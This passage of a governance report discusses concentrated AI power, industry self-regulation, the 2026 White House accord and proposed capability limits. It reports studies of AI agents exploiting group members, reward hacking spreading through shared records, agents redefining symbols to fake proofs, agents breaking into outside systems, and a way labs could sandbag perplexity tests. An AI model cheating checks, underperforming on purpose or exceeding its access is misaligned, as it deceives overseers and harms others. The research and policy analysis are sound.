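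There is some evidence that people behave similarly. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite experiments in which members of Chilean fisheries often formed a single group when monitoring was cheap. Without monitoring, they formed many more groups, and much smaller ones.

A leader of more than seven players might still behave well if members could leave together, or if a court or an auditor could punish exploitation. Members need such protection more as a centre grows, because each member's threat to leave has less effect.

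### Thirty AI agents choose their leaders

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then had 30 AI agents play the game, all running on GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. They ran five pairs of simulations, with each simulation lasting 20 periods of five rounds. In each pair, one simulation began with a randomly chosen agent leading all the others, and the second began with every agent on its own. Exploited members always knew what had happened and had to leave at the end of the period, though they might later get the chance to return.

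At least two groups of three to seven agents existed in 117 of the 200 periods. Every simulation reached this state at some point, but none settled into a lasting arrangement. Some groups grew to as many as 14 agents before their leaders' exploitation drove members away, and then new groups formed. At any given time, most agents were alone or in groups smaller than three or larger than seven.

Dispersal didn't protect members well. After the first period, leaders exploited members 42.2 per cent of the time in simulations that began without a leader and 52.9 per cent of the time in those that began with one. Leaders took 91.9 per cent of the gains from sharing costs when there was no leader at the start and 104.4 per cent when there was one, so in the latter case the other members as a whole would have been better off alone. A dispersed start may therefore have some lasting benefit, although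 five pairs of simulations are too few to be sure.

Exit did little to restrain leaders because leaders could replace the members they lost. The formula assumes that a departed member's place stays empty permanently. In a group of seven, the place would have to stay empty for about 200 rounds before the leader lost more than it had gained, but each simulation lasted only 100 rounds. In a group of three, it would have to stay empty for about 14 rounds.

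The larger model GPT-6 Sol was more likely to take advantage of this. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave it 1,988 of the decisions that Luna had faced as leader. Sol began exploiting at least one more member in 41.8 per cent of them, compared with 31.8 per cent for Luna. Where only Sol chose to exploit, Luna's written explanations were mostly about the higher fees it would pay after members left, while Sol's were mostly about the prospect of replacing them. Such explanations may not reveal what caused a decision. Almost all the agents were willing to lead under either model, so an agent's willingness to take power was little help in predicting how it would use that power.

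The game can't show how states or companies would behave. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own payoff, so an agent that exploited others was partly following instructions. Leaders had no police or advertising, and members couldn't vote, sue or warn each other about a bad leader. The range of three to seven comes from the numbers chosen for the example and doesn't show how many AI labs there should be. But the finding about replacement probably holds more widely. A lab with a hundred million subscribers loses almost nothing when one leaves, but losing a government contract or its main supplier of computing power could change its plans.

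### Unequal power among formal equals

Supporters of dispersed power often say that it is hard to capture. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that anyone who wants to control the system has to win over several bodies that can each block a decision. Morrison, Adger and colleagues (2019) argue in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* that having many bodies can also make capture harder to see.

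One account distinguishes three kinds of power. Power by design is written into laws and constitutions, where anyone can look it up. Officials and others who carry out the rules have pragmatic power, because they can apply a rule strictly, weakly or only on paper. Lobbyists, campaigners and journalists have framing power, which is the ability to influence what people see as the problem.

Several bodies are responsible for protecting the Great Barrier Reef. Australia's national government regulates it in agreement with the state of Queensland, and UNESCO includes it on the World Heritage list. These bodies all remained in place, but Morrison and colleagues report that officials sympathetic to industry used their discretion to avoid applying the rules to new threats. Industry groups, politicians and parts of the media also portrayed the rules as holding back economic growth, which built public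 support for repealing related laws on coastal development and land clearing.

Weaker groups can use these kinds of power too. Under REDD+, a United Nations scheme that rewards developing countries for preserving forests, national governments, local elites and foreign carbon traders got round safeguards for indigenous communities and took many of the benefits. But local campaign groups used the same scheme to win more secure land rights for indigenous people.

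Morrison and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate an argument, so the cases can't show how often capture happens or whether a single authority would have done better. Lobbyists also try to influence central governments. Morrison and colleagues suggest that loosely connected centres may suit familiar problems where people agree on the solution and have roughly equal power. More central direction may suit new problems where people disagree and power is very unequal, which is a fair description of frontier AI.

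Power can also shift away from the people who are supposed to share it. *Analysis of Power in Lake Victoria's Fisheries* (2019) examined cases in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania, where governments and fishers were officially supposed to manage the lake together. In practice, local fishers and local governments had lost power, while newcomers such as the army and police had become involved. Mudliar (2020), in *Polycentric to monocentric governance*, describes a shift on the same lake from many centres of power towards one. It is hard to say how common such shifts are. Baldwin (2023), in *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, found that most studies give only a brief snapshot of a system, so researchers know little about how these systems change.

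In AI, the imbalance often lies in the supply of computing power. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of hearings on AI oversight, cites the view that almost every start-up, and even AI research labs, depend on a few large technology companies. Two labs with separate owners and safety policies may rent their chips from the same cloud provider, which could put pressure on both, so counting labs would overstate the number of independent centres.

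For European law, *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) concludes that the existence of another product doesn't prove that people can hold a provider to account. They also need to be able to understand a decision, negotiate terms, switch providers or have someone review the decision.

### Institutions that no longer need people

If AI systems could replace everyone who left a group, with no loss to its leader, the threat of exit would not restrain the leader, however small the group. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that something like this could happen to whole societies, even without an AI rebellion or the kind of AI-enabled coup that Davidson and others fear.

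People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people get more of their influence from being needed by those institutions. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so companies mostly employ people to make things that other people want. Governments need taxpayers, skilled workers and soldiers, which has given them reasons to pay for schools and extend political rights. If AI did most of this work, people would lose much of that influence even if nobody repealed their rights.

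Rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue instead of taxing their citizens, offer a partial precedent. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments can be less responsive to their citizens and can use the money to keep the loyalty of elites and the army. The effect isn't automatic, since Norway has remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and its government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and armed forces, whereas a state run largely by AI might not need its citizens for this work.

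Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that separate institutions will keep each other in check. Institutions can influence each other against the public interest as easily as for it. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to sway governments and public opinion. Fixing a weakness in one place can also create one elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, those people come to depend on the government just as it stops depending on their taxes. Most importantly, the pressure that leads rival companies to hand decisions to AI also affects ministries and courts, so they may all hand over decisions at about the same time. Having many centres of power helps much less against this shared pressure than it does when only one centre goes wrong.

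Important work may begin to drift away from what people want while they are still working alongside AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more productive but their output reflects human values less well, this drift could occur even with a person nominally involved in all the work.

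People can sometimes regain influence they have lost. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. A country whose officials could still rewrite an AI-written tax code would be in a much better position than one where nobody understood the code any longer.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, as each loss of influence leads to further losses. Jedlička points out that people act on what they expect. Depositors who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to make them powerless may organise long before it does.

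This objection is reasonable, and it makes the outcome less certain. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to weaken it. Much depends on when people act, because a strike can change an employer's mind while the employer still needs the strikers, but it has little effect once software can do all their jobs. Opposition would have to produce lasting rules while people still had something to withhold, such as their labour.

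Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes. Governments could require people to oversee critical decisions, tax income from AI, and support AI representatives that argue for each person's interests. But rules that keep people involved usually reduce the benefit of using AI, so companies have a reason to evade them. A country that adopted such rules alone might fall behind others. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, and say nobody yet has a plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

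### Many centres that make the same mistake

Centres of authority can be independent and still behave alike. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues distinguish structural polycentricity (how many centres hold authority) from behavioural diversity (whether those centres make different decisions in the same situation). The AI models Luna and Sol made the same choice about whether to exploit in 66 per cent of the decisions both faced, compared with the roughly 53 per cent expected by chance given how often each exploited. Some of the extra agreement is unsurprising because both were responding to the same facts, and the comparison covers only two models from one company. But if ten regulators used the same model to review safety reports, they might well overlook the same danger.

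Centres can also become alike by copying each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, examined this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. Vaid gave the agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Vaid told them not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote code designed to pass the faulty test anyway.

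When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which showed each teammate's code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. When an AI reviewer replaced the automatic check, it approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the record went on to cheat. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted, so acceptance seems to work partly as permission. But agents can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat.

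Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the recent code of six neighbours. One agent in each network was set up to cheat in every round, and no code was marked as accepted. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over the next three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, the overall share reached only 12 per cent. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In one team experiment, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning about an accepted cheat, compared with 20 per cent when the same cheat carried no label.

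The habit didn't always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents who had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation were more likely to cheat on a new problem, but the difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes.

Like Polanyi's jigsaw helpers, Vaid's agents could see one another's work, but they relied on a faulty check, so this openness spread bad solutions instead of good ones. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar failure among agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could make an unproved statement trivially true by redefining its symbols. The system automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and the group had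 soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

Agents may also copy a cheat because they were already looking for one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this possibility about a 2026 case in which OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board. Agents that weren't already trying to cheat would probably not have found the board, so it is unclear how strongly the agents that used it influenced each other.

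Using different models may offer some protection. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another team's finding that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so relying on one company's models would be unwise. Most of Vaid's experiments used a single model, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. The results are direct evidence about labs that give work to teams of AI agents, but only suggestive evidence about how companies or governments copy each other's shortcuts. An inspector who publishes a lab's failings should still be careful not to reveal how to cheat the inspection.

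### Keeping everyone's AI at a similar level

One way to keep power dispersed would be to prevent any developer from getting far enough ahead to ignore everyone else. *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties* (Dickens, 2026) outlines a way to do this, where ASI means artificial superintelligence. Everyone would first get a personal AI assistant that was capable but not superintelligent. Developers would then build a slightly better model, though not one that could defeat all the existing assistants combined, give it to everyone, and repeat the process indefinitely. A developer that kept a new model for itself would risk a conflict it couldn't win against the rest of the world.

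How much a developer can safely improve its model in one step depends on who would resist it. Suppose a developer controls 20 per cent of the world's computing power, and that strength is computing power multiplied by the quality of the model. If everyone else united against the developer, it would need a new model more than four times as good as theirs to win. If only half of the others' computing power opposed it, a model just over twice as good would be enough. The plan therefore requires slow progress and a dependable alliance, as well as wide access.

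Dickens gives the plan only a 1 to 10 per cent chance of keeping power balanced, and would prefer an international treaty pausing frontier development. He points out that the plan would need much the same treaty anyway, because governments would have to monitor chips, forbid AI systems from rapidly improving themselves, and be able to shut down data centres if one party broke the agreement. Supporters of plural AI who hope to avoid a strong international authority would still need one to keep the steps small. Dickens also doubts that gradual steps would help if attack were easier than defence, because anyone with a grudge would have a powerful assistant too.

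He adds two problems that he thinks people discuss too little. Liberal societies protect those who can assert their rights, and most sentient beings can't. Giving every person an AI assistant would not help a chicken on a factory farm, and might not help digital minds if some turn out to be able to suffer. These beings would need their own protections, whoever controlled the AI.

The other problem is conflict among the AI systems. Many superintelligent agents with different goals might go to war, take revenge, or threaten to torture others to get their way and then carry out the threat. Keeping them roughly equal in power would stop any one from ruling the rest, but would also leave each with rivals to threaten.

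## Whether separate companies and states can coordinate in time

Dickens's plan for keeping everyone's AI at a similar level needs a treaty, and states usually take years to negotiate one. Companies can agree faster because there are fewer of them and no parliament has to ratify what they sign. Their harder problem is keeping to the agreement when a rival may be breaking it.

### What earlier treaties suggest

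In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) used the history of trade, environmental and labour agreements to examine whether governing AI requires one international body or could be done by many. They judged that political power and efficiency favour a central body, while slowness and the difficulty of getting many states to accept strict rules count against one. Forum shopping and policy coordination could favour either arrangement.

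The argument from political power draws on a conflict between two environmental aims. Under the Montreal Protocol, manufacturers replaced many ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Climate negotiators were trying to cut greenhouse gases, but no body had authority over both problems, and governments didn't agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons until 2016. The World Trade Organization (WTO), by contrast, is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade restrictions for fear of breaking its rules. This shows how much influence a central body can have, but it also deprived the negotiators of a useful tool.

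Efficient governance matters most to those with little money. Following hundreds of environmental agreements, each with its own meetings and reports, is expensive for poor countries and campaign groups. Separate AI bodies would also have to compete for the same few technical experts.

Central bodies are slow to set up, however. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 per cent under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. The round of talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree a 38 per cent cut among 125 parties. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. A few states that host frontier labs might agree faster. But some states have much more at stake in AI than others, and some know much more about it, and Cihon and colleagues note that such differences also slow talks.

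A central body can also be hard to change, as the International Labour Organization found when it tried to reform its procedures in the 1990s. Lobbyists have only one body to capture, and if it fails, governments may lose faith in later attempts. A system of many bodies would fail only if all of them failed together, which is more likely if they all rely on the same AI models.

Strict rules tend to deter states from joining agreements. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change limited its legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States has since left twice. A world authority over AI would also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership, and the states it most needs as members have the most to lose by joining.

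When several bodies cover the same issue, states can choose the one that suits them, a practice called forum shopping. Rich countries that wanted stronger protection for patents and copyrights moved the issue from a United Nations trade body to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of poorer countries. But campaigners against landmines used the same tactic when existing talks stalled, which led to a treaty banning the weapons. According to Cihon and colleagues, the United States has led most successful examples, so forum shopping is likely to favour the countries that already lead in AI.

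Separate bodies sometimes learn to coordinate without a central authority. The 1947 tariff agreement and many regional and sectoral trade treaties came together in the WTO, but only after decades. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than a patchwork. They recommend monitoring whether existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate and fill the gaps between them. Their examples illustrate what can happen rather than how often it does, so their six considerations can't simply be added up.

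Eleven years from the start of talks to a working treaty would be far too long for AI. Between April and December 2026, models went from completing AISI's attack on a small, weakly defended network to breaking into AISI's hardest network every time. Governments have occasionally moved at that speed. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states adopted a convention on notifying each other of nuclear accidents, and it took effect a month later. But they were responding to a disaster, and the convention only requires a state to report an accident that could affect its neighbours, without giving anyone the power to close a reactor.

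The United States and China agreed on a similar channel for handling AI-related incidents in September 2026. President Trump explained why he had not gone further: "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The Finnish-Norwegian call and Britain's Manchester Compact are more ambitious, but neither would let an international body stop a training run. Governments can quickly agree to tell each other about problems, but this helps only if they still have time to respond.

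### Two industries that policed themselves

Companies have sometimes set up their own inspectors before governments agreed on what to require. The most encouraging case is the American nuclear industry, whose operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the accident at Three Mile Island. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of it *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The operators also depend on each other financially, because the law requires all of them to contribute to the compensation if damage from an accident exceeds one plant's insurance.

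About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant that includes engineers from other operators. They watch the crews at work, review the records and grade the plant. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives have had to hear their plants' results in front of their peers. The operators' mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums and requires the companies it covers to belong to INPO.

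Embarrassment and insurance premiums didn't always make plants improve. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the federal regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the plant's owner a scathing assessment of the company's management, and the two top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on a regulator in the background with powers that INPO lacked.

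A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one by the 1990s. The regulator was also tightening its own rules in those years, so INPO wasn't solely responsible for the drop. INPO's inspections also missed some serious problems. Neither INPO nor the regulator had caught the damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

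In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's main trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety, transport and other matters. They assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. In the programme's early years, the association expelled nobody for falling short.

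Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000). They used the federal inventory of toxic releases for 1987 to 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant's pollution with the amount expected from a plant of its size in the same industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. Pollution was falling across the industry, but members improved more slowly than non-members. A heavy polluter could improve its reputation by joining, and then had less reason to spend money on cutting its pollution.

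A later study of the programme, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) by Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran, was more favourable. It estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about two-thirds. The difference makes sense, because an explosion can wreck the company's own plant and kill its own workers, while slow pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies may keep a voluntary promise quite well when breaking it would hurt them, so enforcement is most needed for promises that protect other people.

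Bhopal frightened chemical companies just as Three Mile Island had frightened nuclear operators, so shared fear can't explain why INPO did better. INPO sent outside inspectors to each plant, and their findings reached an insurer and a regulator that could penalise a bad operator. It also helped that most nuclear operators in the 1980s had regional monopolies, so they could tell each other about their mistakes without losing customers.

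Frontier labs compete for the same customers and staff, which makes inspection by peers much harder. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks examining Anthropic's training methods would learn things worth a great deal of money. The nearest equivalent to INPO is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. Its aims include safety research, best practices and sharing information, according to Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*. A lab can take part in all of these without letting anyone inspect it. An INPO for AI would probably need permanent inspectors who don't work for a rival lab and must wait a long time before joining one.

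It would also need someone to put a price on bad results. Insurers have little history from which to estimate the cost of an AI catastrophe, but lawsuits may give them reasons to try. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class-action suit against OpenAI over the break-in. If courts award large damages, insurers would have good reason to ask for an inspection before covering a lab.

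### Promises made at the White House

American AI companies have so far relied on promises that resemble the early version of Responsible Care. In July 2023 President Biden announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. They promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test models before release, to protect model weights and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. The Associated Press pointed out in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would do it or who would hold the companies to account.

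Two years later, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored the 16 companies on the eight commitments, using a detailed rubric and giving points only for what a company had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero.

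A company that scored zero may have guarded its weights but kept quiet about its defences so as not to help thieves. Outsiders couldn't distinguish a careful, secretive company from a careless one, a problem that INPO's visits solved. The scores also describe a past period, and some of the companies no longer build frontier models.

Trump brought company leaders back to the White House on 29 September 2026, after models from several labs had broken into outside systems over the summer. He published the resulting agreement as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general. The signatories were Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon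 Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, did not sign this time.

Each company agreed to adopt internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. The staff responsible should have enough authority to stop models from hacking or entering systems they aren't meant to. An independent external auditor will assess whether the controls work, and a board committee will review the findings. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to.

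Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force and sets no penalty for breaking it, although the text leaves open turning its steps into law. A group of officials called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is in charge of following it up. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group is building a system for labs to report breaches and other incidents. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late reporting, but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting, on 15 October. They have until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI.

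The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By the end of December, each company is to form a team that monitors model safety, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January, minimum internal standards for those controls are due, and the companies aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

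| | Who inspects | Who learns the result | What a bad result costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Outside teams that include other operators' engineers | Fellow chief executives, the insurer and the regulator | Higher premiums, pressure from peers and, through the regulator, possible closure |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The company itself | The trade association | Nothing in practice |
| 2023 commitments | Nobody specified | The public, if the company discloses it | Nothing specified |
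| September 2026 accord | An auditor hired by the company | The company's board committee | Nothing specified |

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments because outside auditors will check each company. But each company hires its own auditor, an arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat's factories. An audit that finds problems goes to directors whose company would lose money by acting on it, and no insurer or regulator has to see it.

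State law may supply some of the enforcement the accord lacks. Under SB 53, California's frontier AI law of 2025, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework. If a lab wrote the accord's controls into its framework, California could therefore enforce them. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect the state's choices in applying the law to matter well beyond its borders. However, $1 million is a small sum for a frontier lab, and a lab can avoid the risk of a penalty by leaving the controls out of its framework.

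### A limit on capability

The White House accord covers how companies build models but not how capable the models may become. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in November 2026 by calling for limits on the whole industry, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. On 30 November, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, formally proposed limits on how far AI may exceed people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, though they still think it imperative to build smarter AI. The limits would change over time, and a lab would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

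In a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future*, the educational technologist Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". His criticism is fair if each lab decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. But a limit that rises only when a sceptical outsider is satisfied with the safeguards could still hold a lab back for months or years.

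Pachocki's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one piece at a time (a piece is usually a word or part of one) and gives a probability to every possible next piece. If it gave probability pᵢ to the piece that actually came next, then over N pieces its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one-quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing at random among four options. If the probability is one-half, the perplexity is 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity that no lab's model could go below without approval.

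Labs can roughly forecast perplexity, which is an advantage for this purpose. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who later co-founded Anthropic, showed with colleagues in 2020 that the logarithm of perplexity falls smoothly as developers use more computing power. In their data, ten times as much computing power lowered the logarithm by about 11 per cent, which would improve a model with a perplexity of 2 to about 1.85. Inspectors could use such a forecast to judge before a run began whether it was likely to cross the line, although a better training method would make the forecast wrong.

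Kaplan replied to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but doubted that perplexity was the right measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. This can make it much better at writing software or breaking into a network without making it better at predicting text, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do. If a rule restricted only perplexity, labs would put more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which has its own dangers because a model rewarded for passing faulty checks can learn to cheat.

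A lab under a limit would want its model to look worse on the test, and it could easily cheat. Its engineers could make the model recognise the test passages and put half its probability on nonsense when it processes them. This would halve the probability of each correct piece and double the measured perplexity from 2 to 4, while leaving the model just as capable at everything else.

These objections concern how a limit would be measured more than whether to have one. Both companies have now published figures, which is more than rivals usually share, and neither has to accept the other's measure to agree that some measure is needed. That measure could combine perplexity with tests of what finished models can do, such as completing long research projects or AISI's simulated attacks.

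### How rivals could check each other

Labs could trust a shared limit only if none of them chose the test. An outside body would need to test every lab's models on the same fresh, secret text. It would also have to score them per character instead of per token, since models divide text into tokens differently and their raw scores aren't comparable. To catch a model that is underperforming on purpose, testers would need to train it further and see whether hidden abilities appeared. They would need access to the models a lab uses internally, because its strongest model may be one it hasn't released. They would also have to test during training, because testing afterwards could only show that a lab had already broken the limit.

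Testing declared models won't reveal one that a lab trains in secret. The most developed answer is to keep track of chips. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally store a brief record of the model weights they are working on. Developers would keep a full account of each large training run. Inspectors would check the records from a random sample of chips against that account, rerunning short stretches of training to see whether the two matched.

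The sample can be small. If a secret run uses a fraction f of a country's chips, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a run on 10 per cent of the chips, 30 inspections give a 96 per cent chance. For a run on 1 per cent, 300 inspections give a 95 per cent chance, whether the country has a hundred thousand chips or ten million. But the inspectors need a complete list of chips to sample from, and smuggled chips wouldn't be on it. The recording would also have to be hard to tamper with.

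The speed of detection matters as much as its accuracy. Suppose a lab gains as much in each month of undetected cheating as it loses in each month after the agreement collapses. The lab then benefits from cheating if it can hide it for more than half of the time left before the race is decided. That means more than two and a half years if five years are left, but only just over six months if one year is left. In that last year, an inspection every two years, as at INPO, would be nearly useless. An agreement is therefore easier to keep if labs make it early.

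American labs would also need the government's help, since an agreement among competitors to hold back their products could break competition law. A government limit would solve that problem, and a regulator could punish breaches. The limit would also cover Amazon, Microsoft and any other company that preferred not to sign an agreement.

Coordination between states depends on whether they let inspectors in. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to draft it, ran a vast secret weapons programme for years afterwards. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, although they distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do now. Large data centres are easier to find than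 a germ laboratory, but examining a model could reveal its most valuable secrets, whereas counting missiles at a factory gate reveals little about how they work. Inspectors might have to use sealed equipment that both countries had checked and that reported only whether a training run was within the agreed limit.

If inspectors found a breach, no court could fine the foreign government responsible. The other states could cut off its supply of chips or abandon the limit themselves. The threat to resume the race deters cheating only while they still have a chance of catching up, so the limit would have to be low enough for inspectors to discover a cheat before its lead became decisive.

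## How ownership, boards and internal checks affect safety decisions

A limit that every lab accepts is useful only if someone inside each lab can hold back a model its executives want to release. Who can do so depends on company charters, who holds which shares, and safety frameworks. A safety framework is a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

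### One model on its way to release

Suppose Anthropic has trained a model that is far better at hacking than anything it sells, and expects a rival to release something similar within a month. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its specialists assess the danger and draft a Risk Report. These reports come out every three to six months and cover all of Anthropic's public models. Other employees, and usually trusted outsiders, criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. If a much more capable model comes out between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis of it. The officer also approves such releases.

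A tester who thinks the safeguards are too weak can object in writing, and the two people deciding will receive her objection with the report, but she can't delay the release. If she believes someone has broken the policy, she can report it anonymously to the officer or to another executive, and the board gets an update on such reports every quarter. But an executive who reads her warning and accepts the risk hasn't broken the policy.

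She therefore has to persuade the chief executive or the officer. The policy's governance section doesn't state who appoints or dismisses the officer. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, was a co-founder with a large stake in the company. That made it easier for him than for an ordinary employee to disagree with the chief executive, but his stake also gave him a financial reason not to.

Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors, normally learn of the decision after the chief executive and the officer have approved the report. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) states that under the 2025 version of the policy, the trust received such decisions before Anthropic deployed the model. Anthropic now needs approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead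 relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose the same danger.

In this example, the chief executive and the officer need the consent of the board and the trust if they justify the release mainly by arguing that a rival is about to release something just as dangerous, but not if they argue that the safeguards are good enough.

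At OpenAI, staff compile one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who can also decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. This gives OpenAI's board a clearer power to overturn a release than Anthropic's policy gives its board. At Anthropic, however, the chief executive needs the approval of a named officer.

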